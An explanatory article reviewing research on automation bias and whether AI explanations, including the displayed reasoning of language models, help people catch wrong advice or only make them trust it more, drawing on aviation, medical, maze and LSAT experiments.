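# Automation bias when AI systems explain their reasoning

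## Automation bias and what explanations are meant to do

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it in medicine and other fields where software recommends and a person decides. A common proposal is to have the system explain its recommendations so that people can see when its reasons are bad.

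In the best-known case, airline crews in a flight simulator at a NASA research centre had to handle an engine fire just after take-off, some with a traditional paper checklist and others with an automated one. As the result is usually reported, for example in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25% of pilots with the paper checklist made the same mistake. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) concluded in *Electronic Checklists* that more automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information, because crews come to judge the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft itself.

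Those percentages come from very few crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe the same simulation, in which twelve crews from one airline used three checklists. One was on paper, one was electronic but required the crew to confirm every item, and one marked completed items automatically. With four crews to a checklist, 25% means one crew and 75% means three. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) attributes the 75% to the self-marking version. The emergency was also more ambiguous than the usual account suggests. Birds had damaged both engines, the right one more severely. A fire warning came on for nine seconds, and no other instrument indicated a fire. The mistake was to shut down the left engine, which was the less damaged one. Crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the aircraft's condition,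 which fits what Mosier and her co-authors concluded, but a difference between three crews and one is weak evidence for the size of any effect.

Later experiments provide firmer evidence and distinguish two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong automated cue without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, for example by shutting down the wrong engine. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a pilot relying on the autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude with the altimeter in plain view.

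In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on how people use a fallible automated aid. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

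Automation bias also affects professionals. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, even though the evidence against the suggestion was in the image on their screen. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the 40 that followed an initial trust-building run of ten were wrong, so the figures do not carry over directly to a hospital.

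The word "bias" applies only if that evidence exists. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly disagree shows automation bias, but if no instrument disagrees, the pilot has made an honest mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues require that someone with the training the job calls for could, with effort, recognise the evidence as contradicting the system. Information in a database that would take unreasonable time to find does not count, and they would not call an operator biased if the workload left no chance to check.

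### Saving effort and trusting too much

Researchers give two accounts of why people do this. One is that people tend to think no harder than they have to, and an automated cue offers a shortcut. Mosier and co-authors, in later work, defined automation bias by the use of such cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, the pilot can rely on the checklist without thinking highly of it, because it is at hand and reading it is easier than scanning the instruments.

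The other account is that people trust the system too much. They think it is more competent than it is, because of its reputation or because it has served them well, and so they give its advice more weight than other evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that is hard to explain by laziness alone. Participants in a game judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and then chose whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who had judged the other player very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice presented as an expert's had no significant effect.

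The results from Skitka's students give some support to both sides. On average, they guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so their errors are hard to explain by excessive trust alone. But students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid made them more accurate or felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task. The balance may depend on how easily people can get at the contrary evidence. In early work by Skitka's group, where all the relevant data were visible, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted who would comply with it. In later work the relationship was weak, and the researchers argued that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain.

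Jovchevski and colleagues build a distinction on this. Weak automation bias is following the system without looking at the contrary evidence. Strong automation bias is following it after having seen that evidence. (They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as a wrongful deference to a machine.)

Their example of weak bias comes from an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with prescribing without advice. The experimenters attributed this partly to students looking up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

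They cite Rosbach and colleagues as an example of strong bias. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. Switching improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

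A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate, and who has seen the AI do well, might defer to it as a sensible response to doubt rather than out of bias, and sometimes be wrong as a result. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that unsure people can overtrust too, because whether trust is excessive depends on how competent the system really is, not on the user's self-confidence. They give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few gig workers in it, but defers anyway because the system is usually right.

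The loan officer is the more convincing case of automation bias, because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the output and the pathologists may not have had one. People who defer to the AI when in doubt will make both good and bad switches, and calling only the bad ones biased relies on knowledge that nobody had at the time. The evidence against the pathologists is that their switches did more harm than good overall.

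### What an explanation is for

Explainable AI refers to systems or methods that give people reasons or details about why an AI produced an output. The explanation may be a list of the factors that most influenced the output, a highlighted area on a scan, or a few sentences of text. People mainly want explanations so they can catch the system's errors, contest decisions, and explain decisions they are responsible for.

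Suppose the loan officer's system had given a reason for its label, namely that the applicant's income varies too much from month to month. The officer knows that the training data included few gig workers, and can now see where the system has probably gone wrong. The applicant can use the reason too, by sending in two years of accounts and asking for a fresh decision. And if an auditor later asks why the bank turned this customer down, the officer needs a better answer than that the computer advised it.

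An explanation needs different qualities for each of these purposes. It helps people catch errors only if it is less convincing when the advice is wrong. If it is equally convincing either way, it just adds confidence. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which facts counted and which of them, if different, would have changed the outcome. Whoever is accountable for the decision needs the real reasons for it, because a plausible story composed afterwards would be a false account. So an explanation can tell the auditor what they want to know and leave the officer no better at spotting mistakes. Most of the experiments on automation bias are about catching errors.

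How much an explanation could help depends on the kind of automation bias. In the weak kind, the person has not looked at the contrary evidence, and an explanation could bring it to their attention if they read it. In the strong kind, the person has seen the evidence and trusted the system over it. More information may not help them, and a well-written explanation may seem like another reason to trust the system. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and found that explanations meant to reduce the bias can instead reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Both overly technical and overly simple explanations carried this risk.

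### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Much of the research on explainable AI dealt with systems that produced a score or label and a separate explanation of it. Many current language models instead generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers let models use more computing power to generate these steps, with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Models that work this way are reasoning models. Their displayed reasoning is the step-by-step text they show the user with the answer, in full or as a summary.

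An ordinary explanation is written after the answer, while a reasoning model writes its working first. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and computes each piece from all the text already there. Suppose a model recommends refusing the loan, and the officer then asks why. The justification it writes may describe the grounds correctly, but it cannot have influenced the recommendation. A reasoning model would first have written out some working, such as averaging the income over a year, comparing it with the repayments, identifying a bad month and checking whether that month matters. It would then have computed the recommendation partly from that text, so the working can have shaped the answer. Whether the working states what in fact led the model to its answer is a separate question, that of its faithfulness.

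To a reader, displayed reasoning also looks different from a list of factors. It is usually longer and may include calculations, second thoughts and abandoned attempts. This makes errors easier to catch for a reader with the knowledge and patience to go line by line, just as a teacher can often find where a pupil's rough work in mathematics went wrong. Other readers may mainly notice that the system seems to have been careful. *Augmentation or erosion* raises a similar worry about generative models in general, that fluent and assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, and notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

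### Measuring reliance

To find out whether an explanation helps, experimenters need to measure how people respond to right and wrong advice separately. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and its rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, and its rate is the share of right recommendations that the person rejects. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People who have seen an algorithm err sometimes avoid it even when it plainly outperforms human judgment, a form of underreliance that researchers call algorithm aversion.

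In a typical experiment, the participant looks at a case and makes a first decision. The AI's advice then appears, with or without an explanation, and the participant makes a final decision. The experimenter knows the right answer to every case and has arranged for some of the advice to be wrong.

A hypothetical participant, A, receives 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A accepts 12 of the 20 wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 60%, and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones, an underreliance rate of 10%. In total, A accepts 84 recommendations, 72 right and 12 wrong. The table compares A with two other participants who also accept 84. In the last column, rejecting wrong advice counts as getting the case right, because each case is assumed to have only two possible answers.

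| Participant | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 12 | 84 | 60% | 10% | 80 |
| B | 80 | 4 | 84 | 20% | 0% | 96 |
| C | 64 | 20 | 84 | 100% | 20% | 64 |

All three agree with the AI equally often, so a company that monitored only how often its staff overrode the system would find their records identical. But B catches most of the AI's mistakes and never rejects good advice, while C accepts every mistake and rejects a fifth of the good advice. A's checking did not improve accuracy, because A rejected as many good recommendations as bad ones and was right 80 times, the same as the AI alone would have been.

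Overall accuracy can also mislead when the AI is good. If 5 recommendations in 100 are wrong, a person who accepts all 100 will be right 95 times but have an overreliance rate of 100%. Something similar happened with the students in Skitka's study. Those with an aid were more accurate overall than those without one, but they followed about 65% of its wrong directives.

The first decision shows what the advice changed. Suppose that in 5 of the 12 cases where A accepted wrong advice, A had already given the same wrong answer alone. All 12 still count as overreliance, but the advice changed A's answer in only 7. An experimenter who skips the first decision can estimate the average effect by adding a group that works without the AI, as Skitka did, but can't tell whether the advice changed the answer in any single case. However, asking people to commit to an answer first may make them more careful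 than they would be at work.

The denominator of a published percentage also matters. The 38 spoiled assessments in the pathology experiment are about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates, and Jovchevski and colleagues report that 7% as the rate of automation bias. An overreliance rate would count only the cases where the AI was wrong, so comparing the 7% with Skitka's 65% does not show that pathologists are nine times as careful as students.

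Questionnaires are the easiest way to study reliance, but they do not measure it on their own, because reliance is behaviour and trust is an attitude, and the two can conflict in the same person within an hour. Aviation Today describes a trial in which the cockpit's engine-alert display showed pilots a false fire message. Virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. This gap matters more when systems explain their reasoning. Romeo and Conti concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate, and a questionnaire about trust would record that as an improvement.

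## How an explanation raises trust without being checked

An explanation can lead a reader to accept advice in two ways. The reader may test the reasons against the case and find that they hold up, or may notice only that the system gave reasons, at some length and in good prose, and take this as a sign that it is competent. People who propose explanations as a cure for automation bias assume that readers will test the reasons, but readers who don't are persuaded just as easily when the advice is wrong.

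Suppose the loan officer's system labels an applicant high-risk and adds a paragraph about uneven income, the size of the repayments and how similar borrowers have fared. The officer reads enough of it to recognise the applicant. Because the paragraph is clear and specific, the system seems to have read the file properly, and the officer approves the label without opening the bank statements. The officer would have approved it even if the system had misread those statements.

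It makes sense to trust people more when they can explain their advice. *On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2022) compares the user of an AI to a client who asks a management consultant to explain a recommendation. A consultant who hasn't done the work will usually struggle to answer, so a good answer is some evidence that they did it. A good explanation from a language model is much weaker evidence, because the model can write equally smooth explanations for right and wrong answers. Trusting explanations is risky with people too, and the paper cites psychological research from 1991 in which human explanations led listeners to agree even when the explanations were wrong.

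They also explain why the overall effect is hard to predict. An explanation may give users a better idea of when the system fails, so they reject more bad advice, but it may also raise their general trust in the system, so they accept more advice, good and bad. In a pre-test, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Explanations tended to increase automation bias, but there were too few participants for the result to be conclusive.

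Length and fluency probably make an AI system seem more competent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One participant said they could rely on ChatGPT more when it explained more. Psychologists have found that people generally prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and developers tune language models on people's preferences. Kim and colleagues think this is a likely reason models rarely give an answer alone. If so, an explanation's length mostly reflects how developers trained the model, and readers can learn little from it about whether a particular answer is right.

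### The early experiments

Explainable AI grew quickly after 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme to fund it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes users' trust as that programme's central objective. Explanations soon seemed to have a practical benefit too, because people in experiments often made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations.

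Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight of these experiments and found that in all of them the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one, people correctly told fake reviews from real ones 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, including an explanation that nobody checks. People did improve with the AI's help, but that doesn't show they had learned to spot its mistakes.

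Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as the people. A person working with the AI could then do better than either alone only if the person accepted the right advice and rejected at least some of the wrong advice. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by always agreeing with the AI.

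One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, and for the LSAT it was a short argument that an experimenter had written or condensed from a textbook. Every group working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone. On beer reviews, for example, people working alone were right 82% of the time, those who saw the recommendation and confidence 89%, and those who also saw the AI's highlighted words 88%. Adding explanations to the recommendation and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

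That flat total combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. One book review shows how this could happen. It began favourably but ended unfavourably, and the AI labelled it positive. If the interface highlighted only the favourable sentence, a reader could stop there and miss the ending.

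For the book reviews as a whole, by contrast, explanations raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people anyway, and that after learning whether they had been right on each review, participants came to discount the AI. They also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

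In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) measured the bias itself in two other settings, a version of the game Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task. They designed several forms of explanation using principles of cognitive psychology. None of the explanations reduced errors from relying too much on the system, and sometimes they increased them. Yet participants finished faster, found the work no more demanding, and often made more accurate decisions overall.

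These findings are compatible if explanations make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. When a system is usually right, this saves time and raises accuracy, but people also accept some of its errors. Vered and colleagues judged the explanations beneficial overall, though they said the benefit depended heavily on context. That judgment seems fair for a game, but in radiology it would depend on how much harm the missed errors caused.

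### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model can write an argument that a reader can follow without looking at anything else, whereas highlighted words at least point back to the text under review. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations on 308 American adults, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. The participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Theta gave the answer alone, or added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The experimenters got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

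The table gives the rates of overreliance and underreliance, and participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well Theta justified its answer.

| Theta's response | Overreliance | Underreliance | Rated justification, right answers | Rated justification, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
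| With both | 76.9% | 20.1% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. This may be because participants found the explanations for wrong answers about as convincing (rated 5.51) as those for right answers (5.52). They also didn't spend significantly longer on a question when it came with an explanation. The average difference was about two seconds for right answers and ten for wrong ones. Reading a paragraph carefully takes longer than that, so people either skimmed the explanation or let it replace some of their own thinking.

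The high overreliance rates do not show how many people Theta misled. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. The study did not record participants' initial answers, so people who were misled can't be separated from those who already agreed. The comparison between rows is sounder, and it partly favors explanations. They lowered underreliance by 11 points and raised overreliance by less than 5, so participants' overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, even though the AI was wrong half the time. With sources alone, accuracy was 52.6%.

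Sources reduced overreliance even though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Contradictions within an explanation also reduced it. Three of ChatGPT's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted these answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or with no explanation at all. Three accidental examples are thin evidence, but some participants evidently read the explanations closely enough to notice the contradictions. Kim and colleagues warn that a contradiction in a longer or more specialised text might go unnoticed.

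Many decisions at work can't be checked by calculation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which holds annual contests for ventures with a social purpose. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries to a health challenge should go on to the next round. Depending on the condition, they worked alone, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, which rest on personal judgment, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

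Following the advice more often did not lead to better choices. A later conference paper by the same group, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI chose better than screeners working alone, but those who read rationales chose no better than those who saw bare recommendations. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version of the research found that bare recommendations improved decisions but found no improvement from recommendations with rationales. Screeners who read a rationale were more likely to reject entries that an expert panel would have advanced, and less likely to override GPT-4 when it was wrong. "Wrong" here means contrary to the panel, whose scores are also a matter of judgment, so these errors are less clear-cut than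 errors on a factual question.

The researchers attribute this to participants relying on the text instead of checking for themselves. Eye tracking offers a more direct view of that behavior. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants assessed an AI's advice on a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they needed to judge. But they did not accept significantly more of the advice, and their confidence did not change. An explanation can apparently draw attention away from the evidence without changing many decisions.

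### Trust and responsibility

If an explanation can both expose an error and make the system look competent, the two effects should partly cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. In their online experiment, 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI. Some participants saw which features had influenced the AI's estimate, and others did not. The researchers counted harmful switches, from a correct initial answer to the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, from a wrong initial answer to the AI's correct one.

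They also measured how transparent and competent participants thought the AI was, and how responsible they held it for the outcome. Participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches, as designers hope, after controlling for the other two attitudes. But they also tended to trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Statisticians call this pattern competitive mediation because one factor affects the outcome in two opposing ways. The researchers found no comparable pattern for helpful switches.

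The point about responsibility fits Skitka's finding that students made more errors if they felt the automated aid had taken over responsibility for the task. A written reason may persuade the loan officer that the system is competent, and may also make the decision feel like the system's own, so that checking it seems to be somebody else's job.

This is weaker evidence than the word "mechanism" suggests. The experimenters controlled who saw explanations, but not how much anyone trusted the AI or held it responsible. People inclined to follow the AI for other reasons might also have rated it more competent. To confirm that responsibility is part of the mechanism, an experimenter would have to vary it directly, for instance by telling some participants they would have to defend each decision.

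### Do explanations mainly persuade?

Some researchers have gone further and suggested that explanations mainly persuade. Some evidence for this comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, people recovered from an AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% of the time when it showed only its probability for each possible answer.

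The paper was originally titled "The Persuasion Paradox". SmarterArticles' blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) quotes the first abstract's claim that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision without the word "persuasion" in the title or the text. The revision still includes the two percentages, but in the revised analysis the differences in recovery between the forms of AI support were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the form of support had made no difference, gaps at least this large would still have appeared by chance about 5.5% of the time, just over the conventional limit of 5%.

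A result so close to the limit does not show that the forms of support are equally good, because an experiment with only 20 people in each group could easily have missed a real difference. There are also other reasons not to rely on this result. In each of ten visual puzzles, people had to pick the panel that completed a pattern, and the AI was wrong on four of the puzzles. Each group therefore had 80 chances to recover from the AI's mistakes, and people did so 13 times with explanations and 30 times with probabilities. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving network, so the groups differed in which AI advised them as well as in how it presented its advice.

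Recovery is also a stricter test than rejecting wrong advice, because people must then find the right answer among eight panels. Unaided participants solved only 24.6% of these puzzles. Someone who rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong panel counted as a failure, so a recovery rate of 16.2% does not mean that people accepted 83.8% of the wrong advice.

A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect on confidence better. Twenty-seven students answered similar puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it, which was either text or a heatmap. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81. So the explanation made them more confident in their answers without making them more accurate. It also didn't lead them to accept more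 of the AI's mistakes, since their accuracy on the puzzles that the AI got wrong was the same before and after the explanation.

The third experiment, with 80 students and ten LSAT questions, is the more serious problem for the strong claim. The AI was again wrong on four questions. Students who saw only its answer recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also read an explanation by ChatGPT-5 recovered from 47.5%. The explanation group also accepted correct advice most often (89.2% of the time) and gave the AI the highest trust ratings. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI by itself. If explanations worked mainly by persuasion, this group should have been the worst at catching mistakes.

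These groups also had 20 students each, all from scientific and technical subjects, and the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error in one of them. The result needs repeating. It conflicts less than it seems to with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations hurt people on LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. Bansal's comparison was with a display of the AI's confidence, and Cohen and colleagues reused the explanations from that study for one of their groups. Those students recovered from 36.2% of mistakes, close to the 35.0% among students who saw probabilities, and the large gain came from ChatGPT-5's explanations.

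Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers from their review, so their doubts about explanations do not rest on Bansal's or Kim's experiments. The studies they reviewed had 19,774 participants in total. However, they searched specifically for studies of automation bias and overreliance, which may have favoured settings where researchers already expected problems. They concluded that explanations often fail to improve decisions, which is a much milder claim than that explanations mainly persuade.

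The strong claim therefore does not hold as a general rule, but a milder version has good support. People tend to trust an AI more when it explains itself, even before they have checked the explanation, and many never check unless something in it strikes them as wrong. This accounts for why Kim's participants rated right and wrong answers equally, and why GPT-4's rationales influenced people on matters of opinion. It is also consistent with some readers noticing that Brazil's population did not add up.

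*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that most researchers measure how persuasive an explanation turned out to be, rather than varying its persuasiveness to see how decisions change. An experiment that kept the argument the same and changed only the polish of the prose would show how much polish affects decisions. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the kind of task also matters. An LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them line by line, while a reader of a puzzle explanation has to turn sentences back into shapes. If so, the students caught more of the AI's mistakes on the LSAT partly because its explanations were easier to check.

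## The cost of checking an explanation

If people catch more mistakes when an explanation is easy to check, then effort may matter as much as trust. On this rival account, people weigh the time and effort needed to find out whether an AI's answer is right (the verification cost) against what checking might save them, and often decide that it isn't worth it.

The idea fits in a simple rule. A person checks when

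p × c × L > k

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, c is the chance that checking would reveal an error, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and k is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. L and k must be in the same unit, such as money or minutes of work.

In an example with invented numbers, a bad loan decision takes a loan officer 100 minutes to fix (L = 100). A check takes 4 minutes (k = 4) and finds half of all errors (c = 0.5). Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of an error, p, is above 8%, so an officer who puts p at 10% checks. The system then starts to explain its labels and point out the relevant bank statements, which cuts the check to 3 minutes and the threshold to 6%. But the explanations are also well written, and the officer now puts p at only 5% and stops checking, even though checking has become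 easier.

Whether skipping the check is a mistake depends on how often the system is actually wrong. If it errs in 10% of such cases, each skipped check saves 3 minutes but loses 5 on average. If the officer's 5% estimate is accurate, the average loss is only 2.5 minutes, and the officer is right to skip the check. An explanation that also made errors easier to spot could have kept the officer checking, because raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the threshold to about 3.3%, below the officer's estimate.

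### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested the account by varying how much effort checking took and how much it was rewarded. In five studies, 731 online workers solved mazes with an AI's help. Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start, and the AI suggested one. The AI was simulated and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path to it highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

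The first study, with 340 people, varied the difficulty of the task. When no path was shown, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Showing the path made no clear difference in easy mazes, which people could solve without help. In hard mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). This estimate is in the statistical model's units, not percentage points, but an interval entirely above zero is good evidence of a real reduction. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes, but the interval for that estimate included zero (0.92, interval −0.31 to 2.08), so the prediction remains unsettled.

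In the second study, 170 new participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace every step through the maze to use them. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than people with highlighted paths, in both medium and hard mazes. They did about as well as people who had no explanation.

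A third, exploratory study made the AI's errors as obvious as possible. Fifteen people worked on hard mazes in which the AI's suggested path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions, so the 0% is a rough estimate. The blue line also showed people the errors they would otherwise have had to find themselves, and a system that could detect that its own path crossed a wall would have no reason to recommend that exit.

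In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher, but the highlighted path made a larger difference than the pay did (estimated effects of 2.47 and 0.93). In the last study, 76 people chose between solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation as well for fewer credits. In medium mazes, they would give up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. That difference was worth only roughly 2 cents, but it is what one would expect if people weigh effort against money.

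Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the explanations in Bansal's earlier study did not reduce overreliance because they saved people so little work. Most people can judge the tone of a review by reading it, and an explanation of an LSAT answer may be nearly as hard to follow as the question. Vasconcelos says in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

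But mazes suit the cost account unusually well. Anyone who followed the highlighted path would see any error, whereas a written argument for a wrong answer may contain no visible flaw. The researchers also tried to keep trust from affecting the results by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", not saying how accurate it was, and giving no feedback after the training rounds. So the studies show what happens when k and L change, but provide little evidence about p.

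The same group had earlier tried a text task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped early. They think even the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy because many participants skimmed for the relevant words. That is plausible, but this task, which did not show the predicted effect, is closer to ordinary use of a language model than a maze is.

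Money can also push people too far towards working alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that someone who knows exactly how accurate the AI is may still prefer worse advice. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − effort ÷ stakes

where the first two terms are the chances that the AI and the person are right, and the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If solving a case takes effort worth 1 penny and the stakes are 10 pence, the person will accept advice from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate. This is rational for someone whose own stakes are small. It may be bad for a bank or a patient who stands to lose much more.

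In their experiment, 180 people classified distorted images with advice from an image classifier. When people could earn a bonus for correctly solving any image themselves, the share of images on which they simply took the advice fell from 50.5% to 13.0%, but their accuracy also fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. A bonus offered only when the AI had low confidence raised overall accuracy slightly, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and raised it from 49.9% to 57.3% on the images where people were better than the AI.

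### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. A description of how the AI reached its answer may help an engineer find a fault in the system, but someone deciding a single case usually can't use it to tell whether the answer is right.

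They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science. Some problems may take an enormous search to solve, but checking a proposed solution is quick. For example, when an AI highlights a path through a maze, it has done the searching, and the person only has to follow the line to check it. The table gives this and other examples, most from their paper.

| Question | Explanation | Can a reader verify the answer from it? |
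|---|---|---|
| Is there a way through this maze? | A highlighted path | Yes, if the path is legal. A path through a wall does not prove that there is no other way. |
| Which of three exits is nearest? | The path to the suggested exit | No. Another exit could be nearer. |
| Where was Albert Einstein born? | A sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm | Yes. |
| Is this film review favourable? | Highlighted words of praise | No. The rest of the review may outweigh them. |
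| Will this defendant reoffend? | The factors that counted most | No. Nobody can know the answer yet. |

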